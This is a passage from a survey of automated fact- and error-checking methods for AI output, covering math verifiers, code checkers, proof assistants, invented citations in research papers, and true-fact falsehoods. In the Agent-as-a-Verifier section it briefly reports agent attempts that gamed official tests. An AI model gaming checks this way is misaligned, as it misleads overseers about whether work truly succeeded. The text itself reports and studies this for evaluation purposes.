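When GPT-4 flagged an answer, it was right between 88% and 95% of the time, but on two of the tasks it flagged very few. For claims and evidence, it missed seven out of eight faulty checks, which is a reason not to use one model to supervise another model's fact-checking.

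GPT-4 caught between 55% and 87% of Llama 2's errors, depending on the task, which was far more than it caught of its own. Llama 2's mistakes may have been more obvious, or GPT-4 may have been more likely to accept mistakes like its own.

Of the 12 models tested, the stronger ones tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Kamoi and colleagues found that detection did not improve when they took a majority vote over five verdicts from one model, took a vote among several models, or wrote out the steps of the check in the prompt.

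Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, but checking difficult work is still hard for them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, on a very high reasoning setting, accepted 112 invalid mathematical proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. Excessive strictness caused nearly all of the 95 rejections. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. The stronger model was the stricter one, unlike in ReaLMistake.

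### True statements joined by a bad step

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The result is correct, and a line of Python would confirm it, but the method is invalid because it would also turn 26/63 into 2/3. A checker that judges only whether each statement is true would not flag the error in the first case.

*LSR-Ben* (2026) separates computational errors, which are miscalculations, from logical errors, in which a conclusion does not follow from the available information. A calculator can find miscalculations, but finding a logical error requires checking whether the problem and the earlier steps justify the new step. FacTool could therefore verify every calculation in a solution and still pass a wrong answer.

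Logical errors are also the ones current models tend to miss. In *AdvancedMathBench*, errors in reasoning or argument structure accounted for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that the two models accepted. GPT-5.5 made relatively few such errors in its own proofs, so a model that can avoid these errors when writing proofs may still miss them when checking proofs.

### Finding the first wrong step

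If a solution gets a length wrong in step 3 and correctly doubles it in step 5, it is debatable whether step 5 is also wrong. Many benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by testing only for the earliest error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 worked solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A checker must identify that step or report that there is none.

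EvalScope's *process_bench*, a guide to running the test, lists separate scores for solutions with an error and solutions without one, and an F1 that balances the two. A checker that marks every solution correct therefore gets an F1 of zero, whereas in FacTool's tests a checker that passed everything got a high score.

Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary language models with process reward models, which are trained specifically to score each step of a solution. Most existing process reward models did worse than the ordinary models and generalized poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, two common problem sets. *PRMBench* (2025), a larger test with 83,456 labeled steps, also found "significant weaknesses" in process reward models.

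Newer general-purpose models are much better at detecting errors, though finding the first error remains harder than judging individual steps. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses very difficult problems, GPT-5 did well at both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as good at judging steps but worse at finding the first error. Strong models found the first error more reliably when they labeled every step and a program picked out the first one labeled wrong. Weaker models sometimes did worse with this method.

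*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) measures the gap on 100 artificial solutions of 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 labeled 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of solutions. The paper concludes that finding the first error is more than ordinary step-by-step classification. Simple arithmetic could explain much of the gap, however. To find an error in step 3, a checker has to be right about all three steps, and with independent mistakes the chance of that is

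0.941³ = 0.83

The same paper reports some transfer between subjects. After training on 20,000 examples of artificial logic-like tasks, which contained no mathematical derivations, a process reward model raised its average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1% to 19.2%. The training clearly taught the model something general, but an F1 of 19.2% is too low to be of much use for checking mathematics.

### A mathematics detector tried on code

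Step-by-step checkers need text with clear steps, which a chatbot's answer may not have. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid this requirement by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit). They had four larger models mark the mistakes in worked math solutions, then trained a small Qwen model to predict those marks. The resulting detector, TokenHD, scores text without writing an explanation, so it takes little compute to run.

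On one math dataset, TokenHD's largest version scored an F1 of 65% at identifying the tokens in faulty passages. The Qwen model it was built from scored 49%, and o4-mini, a much more capable OpenAI model, scored 71%. These scores measure agreement with other models, because GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels. However, human raters gave a sample of those labels 4.63 out of 5.

The developers then tried the detector on programs, first without changing it and then after retraining it on a mixture of mathematics and code.

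| Text checked | Trained on math: F1 for errors | Trained on math: correct text passed | Trained on both: F1 for errors | Trained on both: correct text passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 64.6% | 98.7% | 64.6% | 98.6% |
| Code-Elo | 49.4% | 99.0% | 73.6% | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | 41.3% | 98.7% | 70.2% | 93.6% |

The math-trained detector found some errors in code, but adding code to the training data made it far better at this without hurting its performance on mathematics. The added data also raised the share of correct code that the detector wrongly marked as containing errors from about 1% to between 5% and 6%, which matters when most of the code is correct.

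GPT-4o-mini wrote all the text in the table and the original training examples. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the math solutions instead, the math-trained detector's F1 fell to 41%. Changing the model that wrote the text lowered performance about as much as changing the subject. Retraining on text from both models raised F1 on Gemini's math solutions only to 42%.

### Cheap checks while a model is still writing

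An early mistake in a solution can make everything after it wrong, so catching it immediately helps. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check equations while the model is still writing.

1. A simple text search finds each completed equation. It skips definitions and equations that the model is trying to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.
2. An algebra program replaces the letters with numbers and compares the two sides. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.
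3. If the sides differ, the system deletes anything the model has written since the equation and adds a note that the line is wrong, along with the two values.
4. The model continues from there and has to find the correction itself.

On 2,700 algebra and calculus problems, this raised the accuracy of three open models from 62.4% to 68.0%, from 45.2% to 48.2%, and from 23.4% to 24.8%. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. The improvement came from answers in which the checker had found a problem, which suggests that the corrections were responsible.

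The same rule can also check finished answers. Depending on the model, it found a failed equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers. But it would also raise many false alarms. It flagged more than half of the most accurate model's answers, although only 38% were wrong, so about half or more of the flagged answers must have been right.

Some of those answers probably contained a real error that the model later corrected. Others may have contained an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions. For example, √(x²) = x is true if x is positive, but a checker that does not apply this assumption might test x = −2 and reject the equation.

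Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a misread problem, a bad strategy or a correct calculation based on a false premise. FacTool's arithmetic check has the same limits.

### Why a method for mathematics failed on facts

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell if its answer is right. They measured how often raters judged answers correctly after reading the explanations. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that raters had judged correctly and incorrectly without an explanation. Guessing would score 0.5. Most of the raters were other language models, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with those of 19 students in a smaller study.

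One method compares an answer with several alternative answers from the model and rewrites the explanation to point out disagreements, leaving the final answer unchanged. The other has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge each factual claim, and then marks the doubtful ones in the explanation. The table gives the range of score changes across three small models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

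| Method | GSM8K (math) | MATH500 (math) | MMLU (facts) | TruthfulQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare several answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Comparing answers helped all three models spot errors in mathematics. On factual questions, it helped little and sometimes made detection worse, while outside fact-checking helped every time.

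Zhu and colleagues suggest that the steps of a calculation can expose an inconsistency, whereas each claim in a factual explanation must be checked separately. This fits the results for SelfCheckGPT, which also did better when a model's wrong answers varied.

The gains are modest. The outside information came from a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than from a search engine or a document, so it would contain any mistake that model shared with the small models. Zhu and colleagues did not test outside checking in mathematics, so it might have helped there too.

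More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing explanations. Readers who rely on the explanation may therefore find a more accurate model's errors harder to notice.

### Running, comparing and reading code

Running tests gives direct evidence of what a program does, but only for the inputs tested. Real projects often have incomplete tests and vague requirements, as Klassert (2026) points out in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, so a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

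Comparing several generated solutions is useful when nobody has written down the expected outputs. FacTool caught about twice as many wrong programs this way as GPT-4 did by reading the code, but it missed mistakes that most of the solutions shared. A good set of tests can catch those mistakes because its expected outputs come from someone who knows what the program should do.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares running with reading as ways to check an agent's work. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. A checker had to pick the best of five finished attempts at each task. The choice mattered for the 36 tasks in which some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed.

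The checker first lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's attempt, so the agent cannot lower the standard by saying that its own tests passed. It then inspects the files and runs programs in a copy of the finished environment. If it cannot complete a necessary check, it reports the result as unverified.

This checker ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of the 36 tasks. The same model did so in 24 when it scored only the written record of each attempt, though a different model that read the records managed about 28. Sun and colleagues gave their checker credit when a successful attempt tied for first with a failed one, which may have inflated its result. They report that it also exposed some attempts that had gamed the official tests, so even attempts that pass a test suite can need checking.

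A model's activations can help to locate a fault after a test has failed. Klassert trained probes on the activations of models as they wrote code, using test results as the labels. At best, a probe separated correct from incorrect programs with an AUROC of 0.90. In programs already known to be wrong, the best ranking put a faulty line among the three most suspicious 81% of the time. Performance often fell on other kinds of programming task, particularly on real software projects. Klassert therefore suggests screening whole programs, then directing a programmer to the most suspicious lines.

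### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics allows a much stronger check than code does. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, theorems and proofs are stated precisely enough for a small program called the kernel to check every step. The kernel accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it. It would reject a proof that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, because no rule permits that step, but it would accept a valid proof that the two fractions are equal.

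If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the stated assumptions, unless the kernel has a bug. It makes no difference how plausible the argument sounds or whether a person or an AI wrote it. A reader still needs to check that the author has not added an unproved assumption.

The guarantee covers only the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone who uses natural numbers for a company's income and costs could prove that income minus costs is never negative. The proof would be valid, but it would not show that the company never loses money.

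The definitions in a research-level theorem need the same care. An example is a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, the statement that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers.

Lean checks each step of a proof so that a mathematician doesn't have to, but someone still has to check that the formal definitions of "permanent" and "efficient" are the usual ones. If a definition accidentally prevented a computation from reusing its intermediate results, Lean would certify a weaker theorem than the intended one.

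Most chatbot answers contain no Lean code, so a checker would first have to translate them into Lean. The translator might repair a gap in the original argument without reporting it, and Lean would then accept a proof that the chatbot never wrote. A failed translation would not show that the original was wrong.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model rewrites the proof as separate modules and a model then checks them one at a time. The developers measured how often the checker found every known error in a text, using the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify and a collection of research papers. The method matched a simpler checker on Hard2Verify and did better on the research papers. Because a language model still makes each judgment, approval does not carry Lean's guarantee.

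## Invented references

FacTool's biggest advantage over a self-check was on citations, where it caught every false one. Citation checkers have since come into regular use, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers and conference organizers ran them on millions of papers.

A reference is easy to check because it has fixed fields: authors, title, year, place of publication and often a DOI, a permanent identifier. Public indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar list most published works under the same fields, so a program can look up one field and compare the rest. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) studies citations for this reason. Judging a technical claim often takes an expert, but checking a reference only requires finding out whether it leads to a real work by roughly the right authors.

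A citation can be wrong in three ways: the work may not exist, the reference may describe it incorrectly, or the work may not support the sentence that cites it. The checkers that conferences use test for the first error and some forms of the second.

### What the checkers found

GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), its staff then examined every reference the software could not find and judged that 100 were probably invented. Three to five reviewers had read each affected paper without catching them.

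In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched for the titles cited in papers from the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. When a title had no match, they looked for the work by hand.

In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) describe Hallucinator, a reference checker they built and used while chairing two conferences, ACSAC on computer security and ICWSM on social media. They looked up each flagged reference in Google Scholar. One invented reference listed another chair as an author and was so plausible that the chair had to check their own publication list.

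| Papers | Number checked | With invented references | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) | GPTZero's staff |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025, published | 17,842 | about 300 (1.7%) | The researchers |
| ACSAC 2025, submitted | 408 | 8 (2.0%) | The program chairs |
| ICWSM, January 2026, submitted | 298 | 11 (3.7%) | The program chairs |

The NeurIPS count is too low. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on 50 of the affected papers, they confirmed 36 invented references that GPTZero had not reported. GPTZero therefore found at most about three-quarters of the invented references in those papers, and it may have missed others in papers it cleared.

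Russinovich and colleagues report a much higher rate. Their program, RefChecker, found at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty of the 2025 NeurIPS papers. The difference may come partly from invented references that GPTZero missed and partly from false alarms by RefChecker.

Two larger audits, both summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), show how much the count depends on the method. In the first, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references with a DOI or PubMed number in biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier did not match the cited work and they could not find the title in major databases. They found 4,046 such references. The share of papers containing one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

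The second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), counts cited titles that match nothing in the indexes. Some genuine references also fail to match, so the researchers subtracted the failure rate from before chatbots were common. They estimate that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Both audits cover the medical archive PubMed Central. The second estimates that 0.27% of its references in 2025 were invented, or roughly 1,350 per 10,000 papers at about 50 references per paper. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, according to a guide by Aaron Tay, a university librarian. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the audit skipped references without an identifier. The higher estimate is harder to judge, because the subtraction would count some real sources as inventions if authors now cite more web pages and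 other sources that indexes do not list.

### How conferences responded

Stringhini and Blackburn rejected the eight ACSAC papers without sending them to reviewers, a step known as desk rejection. The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 desk-rejected 21 of the 1,181 submissions in their first round. ICLR, another large AI conference, treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and desk-rejects papers that contain them. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions.

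ACL 2026 applied the penalty to papers it had already accepted. Its final checks found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them. ACL issued a statement on desk-rejecting such papers and later added that their authors must go through the normal resubmission process.

The NeurIPS board was more cautious, stating that the conference was "actively monitoring developments". *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, took this as a sign that the board did not know what to do about the 53 papers.

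EMNLP 2026 has some of the strictest rules. GPTZero checks every reference in every submission, and senior members of the program committee examine whatever it flags. A single unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected, and its authors may lose the right to submit to the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

Stringhini and Blackburn defend desk rejection of papers with invented references, arguing that readers cannot trust anything else in them. They argue that correcting the reference is not enough because the claim the AI attached to it stays in the text.

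Topaz's own experience is a reason for some leniency. He told Lin Zichen (2026), in an interview for *National Business Daily*, that he had once used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked them all, but he missed a false one that the chatbot had added. The journal's editor caught it. Under a rule like EMNLP's, that one reference could have got his paper rejected and him banned.

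According to the interview, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with invented references in the *Lancet* audit.

### False alarms on genuine references

Penalties this severe make false alarms harmful. On the NeurIPS papers, Hallucinator flagged 172 references, and Stringhini and Blackburn confirmed 107 as invented. The other 65 were genuine, about 2.6% of all the genuine references in those papers. If false alarms were independent, a paper with 50 genuine references would have a 73% chance of at least one flag. Conferences therefore cannot safely reject papers based on Hallucinator's flags alone.

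In ordinary papers, where invented references are rarer, most flags are wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 (6%) as invented. It counted only proven cases, so a few of the rest may also have been invented.

Stringhini and Blackburn sorted their 65 false alarms by cause:

- *Misread PDFs (32).* The program took an author's name for part of the title, for example, or stumbled over a hyphen at the end of a line.
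- *Different author lists (23).* For a chapter in an edited book, an index may list the book's editor instead of the chapter's author. For a company's report, it may list the company. Crossref sometimes returned no authors at all.
- *Works missing from the indexes (10).* These included old papers and datasets.

Indexes cover computer science better than law or the social sciences. Stringhini and Blackburn found that some publishers' papers in those fields appear in none of the indexes. Works in languages other than English are probably also harder to find, since an index may list them under a translated title.

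Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors and faulty DOIs as well as invented references.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
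| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef did no better than random flagging. Hallucinator flagged 39% of the genuine references here, compared with 2.6% in its developers' own test. The documents may have suited it badly, because its developers had tuned it on computer science papers and 65 of the 104 references came from a single document. RefChecker's poor result does not carry over to the NeurIPS audit either, because that audit ignored small differences such as a wrong year. It also usually flagged less than 1% of references, so it cannot have rejected half of the genuine ones.

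General-purpose chatbots are not a safe substitute. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 and similar models flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations in one test. Stringhini and Blackburn had OpenAI's Codex 5.3 write a survey, and 6 of its 50 references were invented. When they told it to find and fix the invented references, it fixed one and invented another.

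### An audit that measured its own mistakes

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's other numbers, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the result in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The revised rate of fabricated references is 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012.

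The original program had read the references from PDF files. Where the PDF lost the space after a DOI, the program joined the DOI to the next words and then failed to find it. It also treated pieces of tables as references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it had labeled as phantoms matched a fabricated reference. Nine of the 13 actual fabricated references were in papers it had failed to read.

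For the second audit, İlter used the authors' source files, which keep the references as separate entries. He also changed how the program handled three common causes of false alarms.

1. Authors often rename a preprint after posting it, and the index of the preprint server arXiv returns only the latest title. The program therefore compared each reference with the first title as well.
2. An index may fail to answer. OpenAlex, for example, was down on the day of a sample run by Stringhini and Blackburn. İlter's program recorded such cases as "not checked" instead of "not found".
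3. Websites, software and datasets went into a category of their own, since scholarly indexes often omit them.

The program still left 326 references for review by hand, most of them real. İlter reviewed them alone, with verdicts drafted by an AI assistant, so the count of 13 could be off by a few. But reaching the original 17% would require more than a hundred times as many fabrications.

Ordinary mistakes were more common than fabrications. İlter's program found 41 real works with a faulty identifier, usually one belonging to another paper. One survey credited an article in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", apparently garbling the name of the article's illustrator, Paweł Jońca. People also make such mistakes without software. In *Agent Skill*, Turner (2026) admits to citing a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne when he meant their 2007 one.

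FacTool counts a citation with the wrong year as false, while Russinovich and colleagues ignore wrong years and count only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists. FacTool's rule suits an author correcting a draft, but the narrower rule is a much fairer basis for accusing someone of misconduct.

### Inventions made of real parts

Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter reports were what he calls chimeric references, which combine pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites a paper on "ContrastiveMix" for understanding spoken language, by Lin, Chen and Liu. The real ContrastiveMix paper is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about searching across languages.

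These references can pass each of the usual checks. A title search may find a similar real title, so that the difference looks like a small mistake. Comparing authors helps only if the search has found the right work, and it exposed just two of the nine. Two others had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number seemed to confirm them. Only 5 of the 13 were among the 49 references that looked most like fabrications in the first automatic pass.

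*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a checker that relies on one index, Semantic Scholar. The checker missed six of the NeurIPS fabrications, and the paper attributes these misses to fakes that combine several kinds of deception.

Stringhini and Blackburn found some invented references listed in Google Scholar, because AI-generated papers on arXiv had cited them. A checker such as FacTool, which relies on Google Scholar's first result, could accept such a reference as genuine.

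### Whether the source supports the sentence

Even when a cited work exists and the reference to it is correct, the work may not contain what the citing sentence attributes to it. To check this, a program has to obtain the work and compare the claim with it. The checkers tested on LLM-AggreFact do this kind of comparison, but are given the document.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool for stock market reports written by AI research agents, which search the web and cite what they find. GPT-5 extracts each claim with its link. The tool opens the link, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the page supports the claim. If the tool cannot read the page, GPT-4o searches the web for the cited source.

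The next table gives the share of claims that failed. Each agent wrote reports in the style of two financial firms, A and B. "Uncheckable" means the link was too general, kept changing or did not open.

| Agent | Style A: unsupported | Style A: uncheckable | Style B: unsupported | Style B: uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 19% | 6% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemini | 17% | 13% | 12% | 43% |
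| Grok | 34% | 13% | 46% | 14% |

In Haque and colleagues' results, the share of claims that could not be verified from their citations ranges from 14% for OpenAI's agent to 59% for Grok, although they write that it was 10% to 20%.

In one example, a report stated that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the authority's page on the case. The page exists and covers the case, but it gives the closing date as November 3. A checker that only confirmed that the source exists would have passed this citation.

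In the second example, a report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys as about $35 billion but linked to a page that does not exist. Haque and colleagues found no copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. This is likely but not certain, because the archive does not save every page.

The third report gave the correct number of Amazon shares, about 10.6 billion, but cited a real article that doesn't contain the number. An editor checking whether the number is right would call flagging this as an error a false alarm, but an investor who needs to trace the number to its source can't use the citation.

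The tool's accuracy is uncertain. Haque and colleagues compared their AI graders of writing quality with human experts, but they report no such comparison for the claim checker. They also ran a related check on reports by professional analysts. These reports mostly lack citations, so GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence. It marked 4.7% of the claims in one firm's reports as errors. The researchers looked into some of these and found that they generally came from rounding or conflicting sources. For example, one analyst wrote that Johnson & Johnson bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, and the model marked this as an error, giving the figure as $6.5 billion.

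## MontageLie: falsehoods made of true statements

Checkers such as FacTool and SAFE judge each claim separately. This method loses nothing when the items are independent, like references in a bibliography. But the sentences of a story or an explanation depend on one another, so these checkers can approve a text in which every claim is true but the events are in the wrong order or one of them has the wrong cause.

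Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on falsehoods made of true statements. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, the two break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

### Three true events and a false story

Suppose a company's records list three events in this order:

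1. Lena reports a safety fault to her manager.
2. The company fires Lena.
3. Lena gives internal documents to a newspaper.

Suppose a chatbot summarizes a set of records as follows: "The company makes elevators. Lena reported a safety fault to her manager. She gave internal documents to a newspaper. The company fired her." Readers will probably conclude that the company fired Lena for leaking documents, but she leaked them only after she was fired. If the records also say that the company makes elevators, a checker that splits the summary into four claims will find support for all four and give the summary a perfect score.

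Zheng and colleagues measure reordering by the share of event pairs in the wrong order, which they call the shuffle degree. Three events form three pairs, and the summary reverses one of them, so its shuffle degree is 1/3.

They made the texts for their benchmark, MontageLie, in four steps.

1. They collected 1,303 summaries of literary texts and television episodes, together with the originals.
2. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events.
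3. A program reordered each list four times. The shuffle degree was between 0.80 and 0.90 for the "easy" version and between 0.05 and 0.15 for the "extreme" one, with two levels in between.
4. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from each reordered list, adding one event at a time as if it had happened after the others.

The extreme version is the hardest to detect because it reverses so few pairs of events, only three to six of the 45 in a list of ten.

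Two people reviewed 200 of the misleading summaries. At every difficulty level, they found that at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% left the events themselves intact. Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the true and false summaries with devices such as flashbacks. This hardly changed the checkers' scores, so the scores did not simply reflect how a story was told.

### Checking claims and checking the whole text

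The table gives the AUROC for telling true summaries from misleading ones. The average covers all four levels.

| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Single claims | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-2 | Overlap of word pairs | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
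| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Claims and their order | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from its design. The same model did better when given the whole summary, but it still gave many misleading summaries good scores.

The test probably understates what whole-text reading can do. Zheng and colleagues told the models to look for unsupported facts, not to check the order of events. The models could answer only with a number from 1 to 5, so true and false summaries must often have received the same score. All of the models are also weak by current standards.

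DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It sorts claims into events and descriptions, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the supported events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

α is the share of claims that are events, *E* is the share of events that the source supports, and *D* is the share of descriptions that it supports. *O* is 1 minus the shuffle degree. The summary about Lena has three events and one description, so α is 0.75. All the claims are true, so *E* and *D* are both 1. *O* is 0.67, which makes the score 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a summary in the right order.

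On MontageLie, DoveScore beat the other claim-based and sentence-based checkers by more than 8 points, but beat GPT-4o-mini's reading of the whole summary by only 1 point. This is a modest result for a method that looks for exactly the change the benchmark makes. The sorting step is probably the weak point, because the formula would separate most of the texts if the model reliably worked out the order of events. Zheng and colleagues also identify this step as needing further work.

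Mixing up people can have the same effect as mixing up events. Michael Jordan won six NBA championships, and another Michael Jordan is a well-known professor at Berkeley. A paragraph that credits one man with both careers is false, although a search will support each claim. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that four open models tended to mix up people and things in this way. When the researchers corrected FActScore for such mix-ups, the models' scores fell by more than 10%.

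A detector that reads the whole text can still be misled, because models also draw false conclusions from true fragments. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that AI agents inferred times, numbers and intentions that the fragments did not establish.

### Errors that splitting hides

Splitting text into claims can also distort the meaning of a single sentence. In an example from *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot wrote that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the price drop without the condition, which turned a hypothetical into a forecast. With the condition, the claim takes about 20 words, more than FacTool's extraction prompt allows.

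Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those lacked a condition. Liu and colleagues then had people complete such claims by hand in another set of answers, chosen because it had many incomplete claims. The verdict changed for 25% of the completed claims. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the missing context had made the answers look more accurate than they were. If the rate were the same in the first set, completing its incomplete claims would change the verdict for about 3% of all its claims.

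Pronouns cause another kind of error. An example in *Factcheck-Bench* states that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and, "as such, it does not have a king". If the splitter replaces "it" with "Canada", it produces a claim that was true under Elizabeth II, when Canada had a queen. If the splitter uses "a constitutional monarchy" instead, the claim is false, because Spain is one and has a king.

The same sentence contains an error of implication. *Factcheck-Bench* gives one way to split it, into "Canada is a constitutional monarchy" and "Canada does not have a king". Both claims were true under Elizabeth II, but the split drops the words "as such", which wrongly imply that constitutional monarchies don't have kings. For a similar reason, wrong mathematical solutions made of correct calculations can pass a check.

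A text can also imply something false by leaving a fact out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a collection of news previews that mislead in this way. Suppose a summary correctly reports that Lena complained and that the company then fired her, but omits that it laid off 200 other people the same day. DoveScore would give this summary a perfect score, because its claims are true and in the right order.

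Finally, the splitter may never extract the false detail. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that the American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes. If the splitter reduces this to "numerous stars and stripes", the detector won't check the numbers.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured what share of the checkable details in Microsoft Copilot's answers appeared in the extracted claims. SAFE's claims covered 87% of these details, and VeriScore's covered only 56%. If errors were equally common in the covered and uncovered details, VeriScore could catch only 56% of the errors even if it judged every claim perfectly.

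### How finely to split

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that splitting a text into claims improved a checker's verdicts in some studies and worsened them in others. The effect seems to depend heavily on the evidence that comes with each claim.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on rumors posted on Twitter during news events. They split 399 rumors into 1,169 claims. Annotators labeled each claim and marked the sentences in news articles relevant to it. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged whether each rumor was true, with different kinds of help. F1 is the average of the scores for true and false rumors.

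| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Claims with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Claims with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

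The best result is an upper limit, because the human verdicts revealed much of the answer. When the model used its own verdicts, splitting helped only if people had picked the right evidence for each claim. The results with the model's own verdicts appear to come from a smaller test set, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.60 may be chance, but the fall to 0.43 is too large to dismiss as chance.

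Akhter and colleagues tested splitting on MMM-Fact, a larger collection of fact-checks, where the individual claims had neither verdicts nor separate evidence. Splitting lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. FacTool and SAFE search separately for each claim, which is closer to the conditions that favor splitting, but only when the search finds the right page.

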